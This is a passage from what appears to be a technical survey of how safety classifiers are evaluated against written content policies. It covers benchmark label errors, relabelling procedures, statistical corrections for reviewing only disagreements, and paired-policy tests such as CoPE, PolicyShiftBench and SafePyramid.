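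Suleymanov and colleagues' description of JailJudge's rules doesn't settle the matter. They mention 14 hazard codes, but these may not be the same as Llama Guard's 14 categories, which include specialised advice. They give S10 as JailJudge's code for defamation, while S10 in Llama Guard's list is hate. Their examples of what JailJudge covers include fraud, privacy and intellectual property, but not health.

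The verdict under the MLCommons policy isn't certain either. Suleymanov and colleagues justify it by quoting a rule against false information presented as fact. That rule does not appear in the condensed MLCommons policy they printed for gpt-oss-safeguard, although it may be in the version CourtGuard used. They also cite a ban on prompts that try to bypass safeguards, but the request as printed contains no such attempt. The closest rule in the condensed policy prohibits recommending medical actions without admitting uncertainty or advising the user to consult a professional. The published excerpt omits part of the response, and a disclaimer in the missing part could make the response permissible under that rule.

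JailJudge's annotation guidelines and the full response would be the best evidence. If the guidelines don't clearly cover health advice, the labels of similar items could help. Consistent "safe" labels for other false remedies would suggest an unstated rule that allowed them, while a single "safe" among many "unsafe" labels would suggest a mistake. The individual annotators' votes would be useful for the same reason. An investigator could also have new annotators label the exchange under JailJudge's guidelines, without telling them CourtGuard's verdict.

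A label error seems slightly more likely because the two policies are said to match closely. But the evidence is too weak to call this case a proven annotator mistake, and the same is true of most of the published examples.

### Three WildGuard labels and one verdict

Some of the changed labels may result from how WildGuard's labels were combined rather than from disagreement with the annotators. CourtGuard produces one overall verdict, so an evaluator has to reduce WildGuard's separate labels for the prompt, the response and refusal to a single label before comparing it with that verdict. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that this step can lose information.

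The next table shows three ways to decide whether an exchange is unsafe. The combined rule, which was used to convert the WildGuard classifier's output, counts an exchange as unsafe if the response is harmful, or if the prompt is harmful and the model complies.

| Exchange | Prompt label only | Response label only | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, clear refusal | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
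| Harmful prompt, compliant but harmless answer | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Harmful prompt, refusal followed by harmful instructions | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless prompt, harmful answer | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Only the third exchange gets the same verdict under every rule, and even that one would be labeled safe if the evaluator assumed that any refusal makes an exchange safe. The appendix lists responses that refuse and then comply as one of the main reasons for changing WildGuard labels. The annotators could have correctly marked such a response as both a refusal and harmful, in which case the audit corrected only the conversion.

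ToxicChat has a similar problem. The appendix reports that several ToxicChat exchanges have an empty response. The audit treats these exchanges as safe because an empty response can't break a policy on responses, but ToxicChat's labels apply to the user's message. "Toxic" and "safe" can both be correct because they describe different texts. An evaluator can avoid the conflict by scoring each classifier only against labels for the text it was asked to judge.

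## Relabelling a benchmark under the written policy

Scoring each classifier only on the text it judged removes unit mismatches, but differences in threshold, scope and context remain until somebody relabels the items under the target policy. Language models do nearly all of this work in the cheapest methods, while several experts read every item in the strictest. An operator who only wants to correct a score can relabel a few hundred items and estimate the rest.

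Some benchmarks need little relabelling. Suleymanov and colleagues expect few disputes over AdvBenchM, a set of human-verified attacks on chatbots, because any common policy would clearly prohibit most of its samples. Relabelling matters more for sets with many borderline items, such as ToxicChat and BeaverTails.

### Writing items to fit a rule

The easiest way to get a label that matches a rule is to start with the rule and write an item that breaks it. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *POLY-GUARD*, which is a different work from the PolyGuard-Qwen classifier in Qwen's comparison. They collected more than 150 real policy documents from eight domains, including social media, finance, law and education. The documents include the EU's AI Act and the 2025 oversight report of FINRA, which regulates American brokers.

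GPT-4o split the documents into more than 1,000 rules, each prohibiting one thing. Models with weak safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule, and a second prompt turned each violation into a permitted version with as few edits as possible. This produced over 100,000 items, each labelled by whether it was written as a violation or as a permitted version.

Real documents are a clear improvement on a taxonomy that a research team made up, because a bank can pick out the items written for rules it has to follow. But each label is based on the instruction in the prompt, and the model may have written something else. For the permitted versions, the instruction is to keep the sensitive subject and change the purpose to something like awareness, education or satire. Every "safe" label therefore assumes that the source document makes an exception for such purposes. Many documents do,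 but a platform that bans some kind of content outright would want a satirical version flagged too. An operator could check a hundred of the "safe" items against the source documents to see how often the exception is missing.

### Binocular Labeling

More often, an operator already has the items, perhaps from its own traffic, and needs labels for them. Chakrabarti and colleagues developed a mostly automated procedure for this, called Binocular Labeling, when they built the data for CoPE. Claude 3 Opus rewords the policy, and SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4 and accepts any written policy, assigns the labels.

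1. A person drafts the policy, with a definition of the harm, a list of what violates it, the exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. Claude rewrites the draft, changing the language as much as it can while keeping the meaning, and a person tidies up the result.
3. SafetyKit labels every item under the reworded policy, then labels the same items again under the original.
4. People set aside the items with matching labels and read only the mismatches. For each one, they keep the label that is more faithful to the original wording.
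5. They revise the policy to clarify whatever caused the mismatches, with help from the explanations that SafetyKit gives for its labels.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 with the revised policy until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

The F1 here is computed with one set of labels as the ground truth and the other as a classifier's output. Swapping the two sets doesn't change the score. After the last round, people also review the items whose labels differed between versions of the policy and decide the final labels.

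Suppose the health service drafts the rule "do not help anyone make or sell illegal drugs", and Claude rewords it as "do not assist with the manufacture or supply of illicit substances". A user asks how to divide a bag of pills among four friends. SafetyKit might allow the question under the first wording, because nobody is selling anything, and flag it under the second, because giving pills to friends is a form of supply. The mismatch shows a reviewer that the draft is unclear about sharing, and the reviewer can add a sentence to clarify it.

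This is a quick way to find vague wording, and it spared Chakrabarti and colleagues from labelling the vast majority of their items by hand. But the operator must then put the revised policy in the classifier's prompt, or the labels and the prompt will again follow different rules. An operator whose rules come from a regulator can't rewrite them, but can add notes on interpretation for both the labellers and the classifier.

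### Mistakes that both wordings share

A high F1 between the two runs shows that the labelling model applies both wordings similarly, but it could be misapplying both in the same way. Suppose the model flags all 200 violations among the drug benchmark's 1,000 prompts under both wordings, along with 60 permitted harm-reduction questions that mention doses. Under each wording, it also flags ten other harm-reduction questions that it allows under the other wording.

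Each run flags 270 prompts, and 260 of these are the same, so the F1 between the runs is 0.96 and the procedure stops. Reviewers read the 20 mismatches and correct them all. Both runs flag the 60 dose questions, so nobody reads them, and they enter the ground truth as violations.

Chakrabarti and colleagues define a policy as clear when people who read it independently agree with an F1 of at least 0.9. But their stopping rule measures whether SafetyKit gives the same labels across runs. The final manual correction doesn't solve this, because it also covers only items whose labels differed between runs. Most of CoPE's test labels appear to come from the same procedure as its training labels, so if CoPE learned to misread a policy the way SafetyKit does, its score would rise.

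The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of the prompts with matching labels as well. In the example, 60 of the 980 matching labels are wrong. A random sample of 100 would include about six of these, and the chance of finding none is below 1%.

Using several labelling models helps, but it leaves the same gap. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets, including ToxicChat, BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and OpenAI's moderation set, under a single taxonomy of 15 harms. Their reason was that simply mapping the old labels onto new categories introduces mismatches. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each labelled every item. If all three chose the same verdict and the same categories, their label became final, and people decided the remaining items.

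Mo and colleagues call the result a human-annotated benchmark, but 20,133 of the labels (62%) came from the three models alone. Requiring agreement on the categories as well as the verdict is stricter than an ordinary vote and sent many more items to people. As with BabelSafe's five voters, this method can't catch an error that all the models make. The people who settled the disputes also worked with examples from the original datasets, which may have brought back some of the old annotators' rules.

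### Human checks and expert labels

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, checked a sample of model-made labels against people's independent judgement. Their benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, has about 60,000 pairs, each matching a record of a web-browsing agent's actions with a short rule, such as not clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. People labelled a first batch to set the standard. The model gpt-oss-120b then imitated their labelling on the rest, and people reviewed the cases where it was unsure or inconsistent.

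When people independently relabelled 287 of the pairs, they agreed with the benchmark 89.8% of the time. Given the sample size, agreement over the whole benchmark is probably between 86% and 93%. Wen and colleagues consider this reliable, and it may be good enough for training a classifier.

The benchmark is less useful for ranking good classifiers, because the best ones also score about 90%. The team's own PolicyGuard-4B has an accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 90.5% for Llama-3.3-70B and 89.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. If the people were right whenever they disagreed with the benchmark, a perfect model would also score about 90%, and the benchmark couldn't distinguish it from these three. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to ambiguous rules or records, so the people were probably not always right, but this also means that many of the disputed items have no clear correct label.

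*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark that shows what stricter labelling involves. It tests whether a classifier blocks an AI agent's unauthorised actions and allows its authorised ones. Each of its 50 scenarios describes one operation in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. For example, a refund may be lawful while an employee's delegated authority is active but forbidden after a manager revokes that authority.

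Three annotators with experience in security and access control each labelled all 200 contexts. They saw the same policy, request and evidence as the classifiers, but not each other's labels or any model's predictions. A shared guideline gave one lawful and one forbidden example for each of 14 types of authorisation. All three agreed on 186 contexts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.91.

The annotators then settled the other 14 contexts by adjudication, discussing each one until they reached a final label. In three cases the final label was the opposite of the majority's, so a majority vote alone would have given a different label for more than a fifth of the disputed contexts. All 200 final labels match the reference answers that Jing and colleagues had already fixed for scoring. This is strong confirmation only if nobody in the discussion knew those answers.

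Like Binocular Labeling, adjudication can't catch errors in the items on which everyone agreed, because it skips them. Jing and colleagues checked those items too by encoding the 50 policies as logical expressions and linking each fact to the passage that states it. Two separately written programs evaluated the expressions, and both reproduced 198 of the 200 labels and returned "unresolved" for the other two. This result makes it unlikely that the annotators got a date or a spending limit wrong, but it can't show that they interpreted the policies correctly, because whoever encoded a policy had to interpret it first.

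Jing and colleagues also had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, label the contexts. It disagreed with the experts on 17 of its 196 usable answers and was stricter than them on 16 of those. Jing and colleagues changed no labels on the basis of these disagreements, which was sensible because a cautious model's errors would show the same pattern.

The labels still have some weaknesses. All three annotators work in security, and a doctor or a banker might read some of the policies differently. The annotators saw the four contexts of a scenario together, which made the important difference easier to spot and might have let them guess that two were lawful. 64 of the 200 contexts have notes about an assumption or a convention, such as how to treat time zones, so even a policy written for a test needs a good deal of interpretation.

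The scores may be the best evidence that the labels follow the written policy. Two of the tested models, gpt-oss-safeguard and the larger Qwen3.5-27B, matched the experts' labels on all 160 contexts in the test split. A model that follows the policy couldn't match every label if some labels departed from the policy.

For some policies, software can assign the labels. The second part of AuthorizationPairs contains 1,594 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that decide who may access what. The policies are written in code, and the systems compute the right answers. In one example, Bob owns a document inside a folder and asks to view the folder, which the policy doesn't allow. On the 1,215 requests in the test split, gpt-oss-safeguard was right 84.2% of the time. Since the labels are correct by definition, all 192 failures are model errors. But nobody can write a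 hate speech policy in code like this, so for most safety classifiers, careful human readers are the best available standard.

### Why checking only the disagreements inflates a score

Few operators can afford to have three experts relabel a whole benchmark. Relabelling only the items on which the classifier disagrees with the benchmark, as Suleymanov and colleagues did in the CourtGuard audit, is cheaper, but it can only raise the classifier's score. The items that could lower the score are those where the classifier and the label are both wrong, and they are among the agreements, which this method leaves unreviewed.

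Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution, and they have argued about it for decades because new diagnostic tests often have to be compared with imperfect old ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies against it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), because the method assumes, without evidence, that two tests are both correct when they agree. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy (its sensitivity and specificity) from the disagreements alone, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

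Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) point out in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that the original score is biased as well as the reviewed one, and that either may be closer to the truth. Reviewing the disagreements removes most of the bias if the classifier and the benchmark rarely make the same mistake, but an operator can't know how often that happens without checking some of the agreements.

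### Correcting a score with a sample

The solution is to relabel a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues worked out the statistics and credit the idea to Meier, who proposed it in 1998.

Suppose the health service has a larger benchmark of 5,000 prompts, and its classifier agrees with 4,000 of the labels, for a benchmark accuracy of 80%. The service draws 200 prompts at random from the agreements and 200 from the disagreements, and has people label all 400 under the target policy.

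| | Classifier and benchmark agree | Classifier and benchmark disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the benchmark | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the benchmark | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Prompts relabelled | 200 | 200 |
| Classifier correct under the policy | 184 (92%) | 120 (60%) |

The estimate multiplies the classifier's accuracy in each group by that group's share of the benchmark:

estimated true accuracy = *W_a* × *p_a* + *W_d* × *p_d* = 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.856

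Here *W_a* and *W_d* are the two shares, and *p_a* and *p_d* are the classifier's accuracies among the relabelled agreements and disagreements. The standard error, with *n_a* and *n_d* for the numbers of relabelled prompts, is

√( *W_a*² × *p_a*(1 − *p_a*) / *n_a* + *W_d*² × *p_d*(1 − *p_d*) / *n_d* ) = 0.017

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.3 percentage points, on either side of the measured accuracy. The classifier's true accuracy is therefore probably between 82% and 89%.

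If the service had relabelled only the 1,000 disagreements, it would have counted all 4,000 agreements as correct and reported an accuracy of about 92%. That is above the top of the interval and slightly further from the estimate of 85.6% than the uncorrected 80% was. The 6.4-point gap between 92% and the estimate is the share of prompts on which the classifier and the benchmark are both wrong (0.80 × 0.08).

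The classifier is right on 304 of the 400 relabelled prompts, or 76%, but this is not a reliable estimate of its accuracy on the full benchmark, because half of the sample comes from a group that makes up only a fifth of the benchmark. To correct for this, each group's accuracy has to be weighted by its share of the benchmark.

The same 400 labels also give an estimate of the mismatch rate, *m*. The benchmark label is wrong on 8% of the agreements and 60% of the disagreements, so *m* is about 0.80 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 0.18. The classifier is right on about 65% of those mismatched prompts. This accuracy, *a_D*, otherwise has to be guessed to apply the usual statistical corrections.

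In this example, sampling the two groups separately gives a margin of error of 3.3 points, barely better than the 3.4 points from relabelling 400 prompts drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The advantage grows when nearly all the agreements are correct. If the classifier were right on 99% of them, the margin would be 1.7 points with separate sampling and 2.8 with random sampling from the whole benchmark.

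For precision, recall and F1, the service needs four groups instead of two: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Hawkins and colleagues give an invented medical example of 3,000 specimens, with 200 rechecked from each group. Rechecking changes the new test's recall from an apparent 90% to an estimated 95.6%, plus or minus 1.4 points. They calculate that a sample not divided into groups would need about 1,450 rechecked specimens, instead of 800, for the same margin of error.

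An operator who only wants to know which of two classifiers is more accurate can relabel even less. When both give the same verdict on a prompt, they are both right or both wrong, so the prompt doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. The operator needs to relabel only a random sample of the prompts on which the classifiers disagree, whatever the benchmark label. To compare the policy follower with the drug filter, for example, the service would need to sample only from the 100 harm-reduction questions. This shortcut doesn't work for F1, and it doesn't give either classifier's own score.

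### Keeping the relabellers independent

All these estimates depend on the new labels being correct, so the people assigning them should see only the policy and the item. If they know what the classifier decided, or which group a prompt came from, they may defer to the classifier or to the old labels. The organiser can prevent this by mixing the two groups in random order and hiding the verdicts and the old labels. The FDA similarly recommends that companies create the reference for a new test independently of its results, ideally before collecting any specimens.

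Results from *PolicyShiftGuard*, the image benchmark, suggest that seeing the benchmark's answer affects people's judgments. People who saw only the image and the policy gave the benchmark's answer 88% of the time on one part of the test and 90% on the other. The auditors, who could see the benchmark's answer and were told not to work it out independently, judged 95% of the labels reasonable. Deference to the given answer may explain only part of the gap, because the two groups had different tasks and a label can be reasonable without being the only defensible one. Still, an operator who wants to know how many labels are wrong should ask people to label the items from scratch instead of asking them to approve the existing labels.

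The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the health service's relabellers made random mistakes on 5% of the prompts, the estimate would fall from 85.6% to about 82%, a shift as large as the margin of error. Two people should therefore label each prompt and resolve their disagreements. Ruggeri's annotators took about an hour per 100 sentences, so at that pace 400 short prompts would take each person about four hours.

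### Items that the policy leaves undecided

Careful readers will find some items on which the policy supports either verdict. They need a third option for these items. Otherwise they will have to guess, and nobody will be able to tell the guesses from the other labels. Jing and colleagues told their annotators to mark a context as unclear if the evidence supported more than one reading.

Removing the undecided items makes the test easier, because they tend to resemble the hard cases that the classifier will meet in use. The FDA gives a similar warning about medical studies that include only very healthy and very sick patients. For test results that are neither positive nor negative, the FDA suggests in its guidance calculating the study's results twice, once counting the unclear cases as positive and once as negative.

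An evaluator can do the same with undecided labels. Suppose the service has relabelled 1,000 prompts and 40 are undecided. The classifier is right on 860 of the other 960, or 89.6%. It flags 25 of the undecided prompts and allows 15, so its accuracy on all 1,000 is 88.5% if the undecided prompts all count as violations and 87.5% if they all count as permitted. The service should report all three figures and the number of undecided prompts. A range this narrow hardly matters, but with 200 undecided prompts it could be too wide to rank any classifiers, and the service would need to fix its policy before testing anything.

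An operator who controls the policy can decide the cases it leaves open. The decision must be added to the text the classifier reads, and someone must recheck every item it might affect, including some that seemed clear before. The operator can also add a general default, such as allowing content unless a rule clearly prohibits it. Every undecided item is then labelled as allowed, and a classifier that flags one has made a mistake.

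When the operator can't change the rules, as with a law, the items should stay in the file with both readings recorded. Jing and colleagues did this with the two contexts that their programs couldn't resolve. In one, a marketing approval is still active after someone withdraws a separate audit approval, but the text doesn't restate who issued the marketing approval. The experts considered the action lawful, while the strict logical version of the policy produced no answer. Jing and colleagues kept the experts' label, described the other reading and recalculated the results without the two contexts, and their conclusions didn't change.

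## Tests that give the same item different labels under different policies

A benchmark relabelled under the target policy measures how often a classifier is right under that policy, but not whether it would follow a different one. For example, a drug filter trained to apply the health service's harm-reduction exception would score as well as a model given the exception in its prompt, until the service changed the exception. Paired-policy tests can distinguish the two models because they use the same item, or nearly the same item, with different correct labels under different policies. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict under each one, so it must be wrong under at least one policy.

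### Why accuracy can hide the failure

Suppose a tester asks two questions under two policies. The health service allows harm-reduction questions, and a school prohibits every question about illegal drugs.

| Question | Policy | Correct verdict | Drug filter | Policy follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to check a pill for fentanyl | Health service | Allow | Flag (wrong) | Allow |
| How to check a pill for fentanyl | School | Flag | Flag | Flag |
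| Where to buy cocaine | Health service | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Where to buy cocaine | School | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The original drug filter, which flags everything about drugs, is right in three of the four cases, so its accuracy is 75% and its F1 is 0.86. Pair scoring counts only the items whose correct verdict differs between the two policies, and gives credit only if the model is right under both. The fentanyl question is the only such item here, and the filter scores 0 out of 1 on it while the policy follower scores 1 out of 1.

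When few items have different labels under the two policies, a model can ignore the policy and still score well. If the share of such items is *s*, its accuracy across both sets of labels can reach 1 − *s*/2. ASSEBench, a benchmark of AI agents' actions, has a strict and a lenient human label for each of 1,476 records. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports that the two labels differ for about 10% of them. A judge that ignored the policy could therefore reach about 95% accuracy across both sets.

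A pair counts as correct only if the model is right under both policies, so pair scores, like exact-match scores, are lower than accuracies. A model that is right 80% of the time under each policy, with independent errors, has a pair score of 64%, and one that guesses at random between two labels scores 25%.

### CoPE's contradictory policies

Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote contradictory policies to create CoPE's training and test data. For each subject, they began with a moderately strict policy and wrote four more, ranging from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. For some subjects, they then made three to five versions of each policy by deleting single definitions or subcategories, such as one protected group in a hate speech policy, without changing the rest of the wording. Each of these subjects then had about 15 to 25 policies, every one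 with its own labels for the same texts.

The test used a random set of texts and a random set of policies, both held back from training. The held-out policies closely resemble the training policies, and some may differ from them by only a sentence or two. Good results therefore show that CoPE can apply new combinations of familiar rules, but they are weaker evidence that it can apply a policy on a new subject, such as cheating in a video game.

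The table gives F1 scores in percent. Ethos is a public hate speech dataset with a single set of labels.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, held-out policies | 91 | 87 | 80 | 74 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84 | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| Harassment, held-out policies | 73 | 30 | 52 | Not reported |

The four models score within two points of each other on Ethos but are spread over 17 points on the test with several policies, where the two models with fixed taxonomies come last. We would expect this if reading the policy improves scores only on the second test. But CoPE also had an advantage there, since most of its training and test labels came from Binocular Labeling.

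The harassment result is harder to believe. GPT-4o had a precision of 100% and a recall of 17%, so it caught about one violation in six and raised no false alarms. It may have applied a much narrower definition of harassment than the one in the policies, or the labels may be unreliable. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they can't tell whether CoPE's own low score on harassment reflects inconsistent data or a difficult subject. GPT-4o was also released in 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current general models.

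The published tables pool the policies for each subject, so they don't show how often a model got the same text right under two opposing policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that there was no established measure of how well a classifier can be steered.

### Near-identical pictures under five policies

SafeEditBench, the test set in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, varies the picture as well as the policy. Its creators took unsafe pictures from an existing dataset and used Google's image generator Nano Banana to change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the pictures under five policies. The most permissive, L1, allows every picture in the set. The strictest, L5, prohibits even a kiss, and 59% of the pictures violate it.

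The test is small. The paper gives its size as 128 images in one place and 62 pairs in another, but the published accuracies under L1 all fit a total of 118 images.

The next table shows accuracy for L1, where there are no violations to find, and F1 for the other policies.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
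| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |

Llama Guard gets a perfect score under L1 because it flags nothing, and it catches no violations under three of the other policies. GLM-4V-9B, a general model, flags every picture under L1, although L1 allows them all. It has the best L5 score of the 11 models compared, 73.4, but a program that flagged everything would score about 74. Either model could have looked excellent on a benchmark with only one policy.

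Training on one policy can produce the same behaviour. After fine-tuning on labels from L1 alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 100 under L1 and 0 under the other four policies.

The share of violations in SafeEditBench differs between policies, and F1 depends on that share, so a low score under L2 doesn't prove that L2 is harder to follow. The paper also scores each policy separately instead of counting the pictures that a model got right under both of two opposing policies.

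### PolicyShiftBench and its Policy Shift Score

PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard*, scores pairs. It has 2,000 questions about 265 pictures, and for 262 of the pictures the correct answer is "block" in some questions and "pass" in others. Each question comes with seven policies, one for each category of risk, such as nudity, privacy or cultural offence, and a picture that breaks any of them should be blocked.

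The cultural policy for Western platforms prohibits only insulting gestures, so it allows a picture of a tattooed arm. A policy for traditional Japanese settings, such as a hot-spring booking site, blocks the same picture because tattoos are associated with organised crime.

Three vision models answered factual questions about each picture, such as whether a person in it has visible tattoos. A fixed logical rule for each policy then turned the majority answers into a label. The models could misread a picture, but the rule determined how the policy applied to it.

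The Policy Shift Score (PSS) measures how well a model handles the changes of policy. The calculation has four steps:

1. Group the questions that share a picture and a target category of risk.
2. In each group, form every possible pair of one "pass" question and one "block" question.
3. Count a pair as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly. The group's score is its share of correct pairs.
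4. Average the scores of all groups that have at least one pair.

Suppose a group has two "pass" questions and three "block" questions, which makes six pass-block pairs. If a model answers one "pass" question and all three "block" questions correctly, its accuracy is 80%, but it gets only three of the six pairs right, so the group's score is 0.5. The score always equals the accuracy on "pass" questions times the accuracy on "block" questions (here 1/2 × 3/3), so a model that blocks everything scores zero.

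The first row of the next table is calculated from the fact that half of the questions have the answer "block". The other rows are averages over the two halves of the test.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that blocks everything | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
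| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

F1 is a poor measure here because a classifier that blocks everything scores nine points higher than GPT-5.4. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model, also has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it almost never gets both sides of a pair right.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B comes from the team that made the benchmark. Its training used 1,908 matched pairs, in which one policy blocks a picture and another allows it. The training objective rewarded the model for giving the picture a higher risk score under the blocking policy. Without that reward, the model's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

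Half of the test uses 12 policies that were not in PolicyShiftGuard-7B's training data. On this half, the model has a higher PSS than Gemini (70.4 against 55.9) but a lower accuracy (69.9% against 78.3%). The lower accuracy is due to one unusual policy, written for an identity-checking service, that blocks every picture that does not show an identity document or a bank card. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right on only about 15% of the 150 privacy questions in this half, compared with 92% for Gemini. Without those questions, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy would have been about 80%, against about 76% for Gemini.

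These failures probably don't affect its PSS, because the identity-checking rule is the only privacy policy in this half. A picture's correct privacy verdict therefore never changes, and there are no pairs to score. So a model can have the best PSS in the table and still apply one of the policies almost completely backwards.

### Text tests with exceptions and edited rules

SafePyramid, the text benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, pairs each of its 1,000 conversations with three policies. L0 has about 16 independent rules. L1 adds exceptions and conditions to those rules, so a conversation that broke a rule under L0 may satisfy it under L1, or the reverse. L2 has the same kinds of rules, written in an invented vocabulary.

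The table shows how often three of the models identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop from L0 to L1 to the exceptions and conditions. For GPT-5.5, the longer policy could explain it just as well. Its exact-match score of 54.0% over L0's 16 rules implies about 96% accuracy on each rule, if errors are independent. The same accuracy over L1's average of 29 rules would give a score of about 33%, close to the actual 35.3%.

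Length can't explain gpt-oss-safeguard's result, because by the same calculation it would still have scored about 18% on L1. When Zhang and colleagues had the model judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, its L1 score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. It can evidently apply many of the exceptions but has trouble finding and combining them in a full policy.

SafePyramid scores each policy separately, so it has no equivalent of the PSS. Because L1 keeps the rules from L0, someone could use the existing data to count how often a model changes its verdict on a rule when an exception starts to apply.

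Other tests make a single small edit to the policy. One experiment in *LPG* deleted only the rule that an item broke, which changed the item's correct label from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" for 64% of the items, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was specially trained to read policies, switched for only 36%. The 64% may overstate how well Qwen3-4B responds to policy changes, because its F1 was only 26.9 with the full policy in place. A model that misses most violations will often answer "safe" after the deletion, even if the deletion had no effect on its answer.

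*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier for the actions of AI agents and gives an example in which only one number in the policy changes. An agent asks to keep some data for 90 days, and the edit lowers the limit from 90 to 30 days. The classifier correctly changed its safety label from safe to unsafe, but its separate compliance output still labeled the request compliant.

An operator can run this kind of test on its own policy. The health service could delete its harm-reduction exception, run the classifier again on the 100 harm-reduction questions, and count how many verdicts change from "allow" to "flag". The edit reverses the correct label for every question in that group, so nobody has to relabel the questions individually.

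### Rewording as a control

A changed verdict doesn't prove that a model understood the change in policy, because it might have reacted to the new wording. Weng and colleagues therefore used some edits that made a policy stricter or more lenient and others that only reworded it. Three annotators certified that the rewordings kept the original meaning.

Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts of four small judge models, almost always from unsafe to safe. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between identical runs. Moving the exceptions from inside the rules to a section at the front was the most disruptive rewording for three of the four judges.

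The judges' smallest reaction to a real policy change was more than three times their largest reaction to a rewording, so Weng and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that the judges react to both with comparable strength. GPT-5.6, the one large model they tested, showed no extra changes under the rewordings. A shift of nine points would still reorder many leaderboards, so it is worth including some reworded policies in any paired test. Rewording doesn't change the correct label, so a model should lose credit if its verdict changes.

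### Objections to paired tests

One objection is that the policies in these tests are more clear-cut than real ones. CoPE's policies had to be unambiguous, and Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Every policy in PolicyShiftBench can be reduced to a logical formula.

Chakrabarti and colleagues reply that the requirement may be useful in itself, because it makes policy writers state their criteria. Zhang and colleagues say that SafePyramid's fictional rules are a diagnostic device meant to stop models from relying on what they already know, not to resemble real policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* accepts part of the objection, listing legal texts and long user-written policies among the things its benchmark doesn't cover.

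These are good reasons for the designs, but they don't show that the scores would hold under a vaguer policy. A failure on a clearly worded policy is therefore more informative than a success, because a model that misses a plainly worded exception is unlikely to do better with a badly worded one.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 real posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, which 20 professional moderators labelled for hostility between men and women on a four-level risk scale. A revised policy with four expert-written exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A model fine-tuned for the task had an average recall of 76.6% before the revision and 65.6% after it. A general model with the policy in its prompt did poorly under both versions, with about 50% and 46%. The paper reports the two sets of scores separately, but its data could also be used to calculate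 a pair score on the 10,000 posts.

Reddit is another possible source, because its communities write their own rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests models on PluRule, a dataset for moderation under these rules. Annotators could make paired tests from such data by also labeling each post under a second community's rules.

Paired tests also contain far more borderline items than ordinary traffic does. All 2,000 questions in PolicyShiftBench were chosen because the policy affects the answer, which may seldom be the case in ordinary traffic. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models increasingly detailed versions of a policy, and about 95% of their verdicts on random posts stayed the same throughout. This probably understates the effect of a real change of rules, because the experiment added detail to a policy rather than reversing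 it.

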